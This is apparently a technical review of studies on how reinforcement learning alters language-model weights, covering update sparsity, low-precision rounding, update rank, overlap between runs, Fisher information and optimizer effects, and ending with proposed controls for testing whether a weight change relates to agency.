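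The researchers then returned to the original model and trained only the weights that had changed in the full run. The new model scored at least as well on the test sets, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the full run. That tolerance is loose, because at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is typical for RL on language models, a thousand Adam updates move a weight by about 0.001 at most, and usually by much less. Many of the original model's weights might already be within 0.0001 of their values in the full run.

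Methods other than RL can also leave most weights unchanged. SFT on correct answers the model had generated itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. The source of the training data therefore matters more than whether the method counts as RL. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

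### What low-precision storage hides

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with widely spaced values. Neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart near 0.02 and 0.0000076 apart near 0.001. The 2025 study counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight near 0.001 could move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, corrected this by making the tolerance proportional to the size of each weight. They found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, later applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models, so comparing the two papers' results shows how much the choice of tolerance matters.

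| Model after RL | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, proportional tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Even the corrected figures cover only changes in the stored weights, so they can miss some of the movement during training. A weight of 0.02 has to move by 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 60 Adam steps in the same direction. If training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, smaller steps can add up in that copy without changing the stored model.

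Purely random updates would therefore look sparse. If each weight took 1,000 steps of 0.000001 in random directions, about 5% of weights near 0.02 would end with a new stored value, compared with 81% of weights near 0.002. With a learning rate ten times as high, 85% of the weights near 0.02 would change. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate did remove most of the sparsity. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits.

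Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because their training software stores the optimizer's running averages in 32 bits and the visible changes repeatedly occur in the same places.

### Why the changes fall where they do

Researchers compared five RL runs that started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle layer this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for randomly placed changes. The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices. A random walk with the same step size for every weight would favour small weights, but it would produce stripes only if the small weights themselves lay in stripes.

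Their explanation begins with a limit on how much each RL update changes the model's output. If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies is at most $K$, a small weight change $\Delta$ satisfies approximately

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of the divergence among the directions that the update uses. With $K = 0.0002$, the weights can move 0.02 if the curvature is 1, but only 0.002 if it is 100. Zhu and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a landscape of steep and flat directions, and that RL moves mainly along the flat ones. Low precision then hides the smallest changes.

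Measuring curvature directly in such large models took too much computation, so the researchers used "principal weights" as a substitute. These are the largest entries in a weight matrix after SVD reduces it to its strongest directions. RL changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would produce some of this pattern even if curvature had no effect.

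RL also barely rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices, while SFT rotated them much more. The size of the updates could explain much of this difference. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT updates were ten to a hundred times as large as RL updates, and a small update can't rotate a strong direction far. A fairer comparison would rescale both updates to the same length.

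Zhu and colleagues found more direct support in a training experiment. When they trained only weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, the model followed the full run closely. Training only the principal half changed the model's output much more slowly.

### The rotation test

To test whether the pretrained weights determine which weights reinforcement learning changes, Zhu and colleagues altered a model's weights without altering its behaviour. In attention layers, they rotated the value matrix and reversed the rotation in the output matrix that follows it. For example, value weights (1, 0) and output weights (2, 0) contribute $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2$. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41), and they still contribute 2.

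The researchers rotated one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model in this way. In another layer, they applied the rotation and also reordered the attention heads. They then trained the model with RL and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

The model computed the same function before and after the rotation, so its behaviour, the data and the reward can't determine the positions of the changes by themselves. The positions also depend on the particular weights that pretraining produced to compute that function. The test gives weaker support to the idea that curvature steers the updates, because a rotation also changes which weights are small. Reordering the heads only moves them, so if training changes the same heads as before, the changes appear in different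 positions and the overlap falls even though the learning is the same.

### One direction or many

The near-full rank of RL updates seems to conflict with a result from Cai and colleagues. For each weight matrix, they applied SVD to the difference between the trained and original weights and kept only the strongest direction:

$$\Delta W^{(1)} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

They scaled this part to the length of the full update and added it to the original model. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the result had on average 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. This ratio can overstate how much of the improvement was recovered. If RL raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, a model at 79.2% has 99% of the final accuracy but only 84% of the gain.

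Two studies from May 2026 found that the weight changes are spread over many directions. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the strongest direction accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning, but found that most of the squared weight change lies in a long tail of weaker directions. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found that the top ten directions accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared difference between two RL models.

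These results are compatible because rank, squared change and effect on behaviour are different quantities. For example, an update with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.5 has rank 1,000, and its strongest direction accounts for 29% of the squared change. If the other 999 directions are mostly noise whose effects cancel, the strongest one could still produce nearly all the improvement. These findings are also compatible with the claim that RL avoids principal directions, because that claim is about the strongest directions of the original weights, not those of the update.

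Zheng and colleagues also used a different measurement from the others, subtracting the weights of one RL model from those of another that had started from the same weights. The difference keeps the independent noise from both runs but cancels any changes they share, so a strong direction present in both updates could be missing from it.

The strongest direction is probably not the only useful one. Cai and colleagues found that several other strong directions also improved reasoning when tested alone, though by less. Keeping only the strongest direction can harm other abilities. For one 32-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues report that the score for following instructions fell from 53.4 to 46.7 and the safety score from 86.6 to 82.2. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve these abilities. The stretching could also have contributed to these drops, since it makes the strongest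 direction larger than it ever was in the trained model, by a factor of 1.9 in the example above.

Cai and colleagues also claim that the strongest direction develops almost linearly. They fitted a linear relationship between this direction and the model's accuracy at successive checkpoints, with an average $R^2$ of 0.914. But each direction consists of thousands of numbers, so it is easy to fit a limited series of checkpoints well, and even a random walk would correlate with rising accuracy. Their forecasts are more convincing, because extrapolating from an early part of training kept more than 96% of the final reasoning performance and sped up training by a factor of up to 2.5.

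### Shared positions and unrelated signs

Wu and colleagues found that the updates of independently trained RL models were nearly orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other, in almost every layer. Their data on two 7-billion-parameter maths models show how updates can fall in the same places and still be nearly orthogonal.

| Share of all weights | Percent |
|---|---|
| Changed in the first model | 14.3 |
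| Changed in the second model | 23.3 |
| Changed in both, expected by chance | 3.3 |
| Changed in both, measured | 11.5 |
| Changed in opposite directions | 5.6 |

About four-fifths of the weights that changed in the first model also changed in the second. But 49% of these shared weights changed in opposite directions in the two models, which is close to chance. The changes in the same and opposite directions therefore nearly cancel, and the cosine between the two updates is close to zero. The common starting weights can determine which weights visibly change, while the data and noise determine the direction of each change.

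Wu and colleagues suggest that each run finds a different "shortcut" for reasoning. Noise could also make the updates from different runs nearly orthogonal, as it does with repeated gradient estimates in PPO. This can happen even when the updates share a useful direction, if noise makes up most of their length.

The weight changes in two models aren't always nearly orthogonal either. In a comparison of a maths model and a coding model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, 18.5% of the weights changed in both, and only 1.9% moved in opposite directions. About 90% of the shared changes were therefore in the same direction. Similar training data or a shared intermediate checkpoint might explain this.

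Averaging the weights of two RL models often harmed performance. The average of the two 7-billion-parameter models solved 82.4% of a set of school maths problems, fewer than either model (87.3% and 90.8%) or the original model (86.0%). Yet when Zheng and colleagues mixed two RL models trained with the same method from the same starting weights, the share of problems solved barely changed. Public models from different groups also differ in their training methods and prompt formats, so orthogonal updates may not be the main reason averaging fails.

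### The path during training

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) followed two 8-billion-parameter models through 960 steps of RL. Most of the weight change came in the first 200 to 400 steps. In one model, the attention weights had reached 80% of their final distance from the start by step 400. Steady movement in a straight line would have reached 42% by then, and a random walk with equal steps about 65%. A falling learning rate or a pull back towards the starting weights could explain the faster early movement.

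The share of weights that had moved by more than 1% of their initial value rose from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960. These figures aren't comparable with those from Zhu and colleagues. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so a stored weight can change to the next value and remain below the 1% threshold.

Cai and colleagues compared the weights with accuracy instead of time, and found an almost linear relationship. This fits the front-loaded path, because if weights and accuracy both change quickly at first and then slow down, the relationship between them can stay close to a straight line.

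Runwal and colleagues ran RL with and without an earlier phase called mid-training, in which the model learned from about 27 billion tokens of general text, maths, code and science. Mid-training changed over 90% of the weights and moved them 370 to 580 times as far as RL did. RL moved the weights by nearly the same distance, and in similar proportions across types of weight matrix, whether or not mid-training had come first. But RL after mid-training greatly improved reasoning, while RL applied directly to most of the original models left scores on a maths competition near zero.

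The amount and spread of weight change are therefore poor measures of how much a model has learned. The direction of the change provides additional information. Mid-training one model with and without science data moved its weights almost equally far, but the cosine similarity between the two updates was only 0.52. After RL, the version trained on science data scored 52.9 on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 35.5 for the other.

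### Sensitivity and the choice of optimizer

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, explain concentrated learning through the Fisher information of each weight, which measures how strongly the weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

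Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer drawn from the model. They proved that the expected RL gradient for weight $i$ satisfies

$$|g_i| \le s\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $s$ is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds half the time, $s$ is 0.5, and a weight with $F_i = 0.0001$ has an expected gradient of at most 0.005. If the model always fails, $s$ is zero and no weight has an expected gradient.

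Fisher information tends to be low when the model learns from its own answers, because changing a weight often shifts the scores of the most likely next tokens by similar amounts. Raising the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally, for instance, doesn't change their relative probabilities.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1%, selected before RL began, achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

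Two studies of language models disagree about whether RL avoids sensitive weights. Zhu and colleagues, who inferred sensitivity from principal weights, concluded that it does. Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity directly and found that the largest gradients and much of the useful learning involve highly sensitive weights. Conventional agents are similar, since their gradients also lie largely in directions of high curvature. The two studies may disagree partly because visible changes in the weights are a poor guide to the gradients. Adam makes the steps for small and large gradients more equal, and changes to small weights are then more likely to survive rounding.

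The bound also applies to a single expected gradient, not to the accumulated change, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It translates more directly into sparse changes under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than under Adam, because SGD doesn't rescale each weight's gradient. Suppose two weights near 0.02 have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand SGD updates move the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001, so only the first gets a new stored value. Adam with a learning rate of 0.000001 moves both by about 0.001, so both stored values change. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of SGD and Adam by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that the optimizer strongly affects sparsity and that SGD can work surprisingly well for RL on language models.

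### Language models and conventional agents compared

The table compares typical training runs. Individual systems can differ.

| Measure | Conventional agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained and often fine-tuned weights |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 in many control tasks, about 0.00006 in Atari | About 0.000001 |
| Stored precision | Usually 32 bits | Usually 16 bits |
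| Limit on policy change | PPO limits change per batch; DQN and TD3 have no KL limit | Usually a PPO-style limit, sometimes with a KL penalty for leaving the original model |
| Optimizer | Usually Adam | Usually Adam; SGD can give sparser updates |
| Length of training | Often hundreds of thousands to millions of updates | Often hundreds to thousands of updates |
| Weight norm | Often grows substantially if unconstrained | Should hardly change |
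| Path | Severe detours, with waves like those of a random walk | Fast early movement; detour ratios not reported in these studies |

The weights of the cheese-seeking gridworld agent may have moved by almost half their initial norm, whereas RL changed the weights of one of the models that Runwal and colleagues studied by about 0.03% of their norm. A change of this size rotates the weight vector by at most 0.02 degrees. If the change is perpendicular to the weights, it raises their norm by about five parts in a hundred million. Weight growth lowers the effective learning rate in Atari agents, but in such a run it is too small to do so noticeably.

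Pretraining alone explains why language models start RL from a different point than ordinary agents, and why useful answers are already likely enough for RL to reinforce. It also lets updates from separate runs be compared weight by weight, because models that start from the same checkpoint have their units in the same order, unlike agents that start from different random weights. This shared start can explain why the weights that change in different runs overlap.

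Pretraining alone doesn't explain sparse updates, because supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers also starts from pretrained weights and changes most of them. Researchers choose the learning rate, storage format, optimizer and number of updates. Pretraining influences some of these choices, since a high learning rate could damage what the model already knows, but researchers can test the effects of each choice separately. A conventional agent trained with the same small steps and stored in bfloat16 might also appear to have sparse updates.

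### Controls for a claim about agency

None of these language-model studies isolates a weight change related to agency. Zhu and colleagues came closest to comparing types of task. They examined models that RL had trained to search the web, shop, plan or fix software, and found the same small rotations and the same avoidance of principal weights as in models trained on maths. Models trained on human preferences showed this pattern too, so it can't serve as a sign of agency. Wu and colleagues mention other RL-trained agents whose updates are nearly as dense as those of SFT, but the training settings weren't matched, so this difference can't be attributed to agency either.

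A useful experiment would train several copies of one model with the same optimizer, learning rate, precision and number of updates. One group would learn long tasks that require pursuing a goal through many actions. Another would learn single-answer problems, such as maths, with a similar success rate. Features of the weight changes that appear in both groups would come from RL or the shared settings rather than from agency.

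A third group would learn the long tasks by supervised training. The researcher should match this group to the RL group on both score and how much the output probabilities change on a common set of prompts, because two models can have the same score and behave differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared models matched on maths performance, 18.8% of weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning and 68.3% after RL. The supervised group should train on successful attempts that the model generated itself. Otherwise, unfamiliar training data could explain a difference between the groups.

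A fourth group would receive random rewards with the same average and spread as the real ones. These rewards carry no information about which answers are better, so the basic policy gradient is zero on average. Individual batches still produce nonzero gradients, and Adam turns even small ones into steps of roughly normal size. This group would show how far the weights move, and how sparse the changes look, when there is nothing useful to learn.

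To measure how pretraining affects weight changes during reinforcement learning, researchers need to train the same architecture from both pretrained and random weights. This isn't practical for ordinary language tasks, because a model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. A small transformer in a gridworld could learn from either starting point, so researchers could see which patterns in its weight changes come from pretraining and which also appear in conventional agents.

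Each group needs many runs because single updates can be mostly noise. If the common part makes up 4% of each update's squared length, the average of 25 runs contains slightly more common change than noise, and its cosine with the common direction is about 0.71, compared with 0.2 for a single run. A difference between the agentic and non-agentic averages is evidence only if it is larger than the difference between the averages of random halves of the same group.

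The final step is to test whether the weight difference causes the behaviour. Zheng and colleagues provide a good example. They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter language model to write programs, with rewards that differed only in how large the test inputs could be. Models whose programs were tested only on small inputs learned to write more programs that were correct but slow. Adding or subtracting the weight difference between a strictly tested model and a loosely tested one strengthened or weakened this tendency, even beyond the range seen in the trained models.

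They also exchanged layers between the two models. Exchanging the middle 32 of the 64 layers reproduced the whole change in behaviour, and eight of those layers accounted for about half of it. Exchanging the first 16 and last 16 had little effect. The squared weight difference was spread almost evenly over nearly all the layers, so the size of the change in a layer was a poor guide to that layer's importance.

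The same method could test whether a proposed weight change affects agency. If it does, adding it to a non-agentic model should make that model pursue goals more persistently in unfamiliar tasks, and removing it from an agentic model should have the opposite effect. Random changes that match it in size at each layer should have neither effect. The researcher would also have to check that general ability stays the same, since a model that only became worse at using its tools would also appear less agentic.
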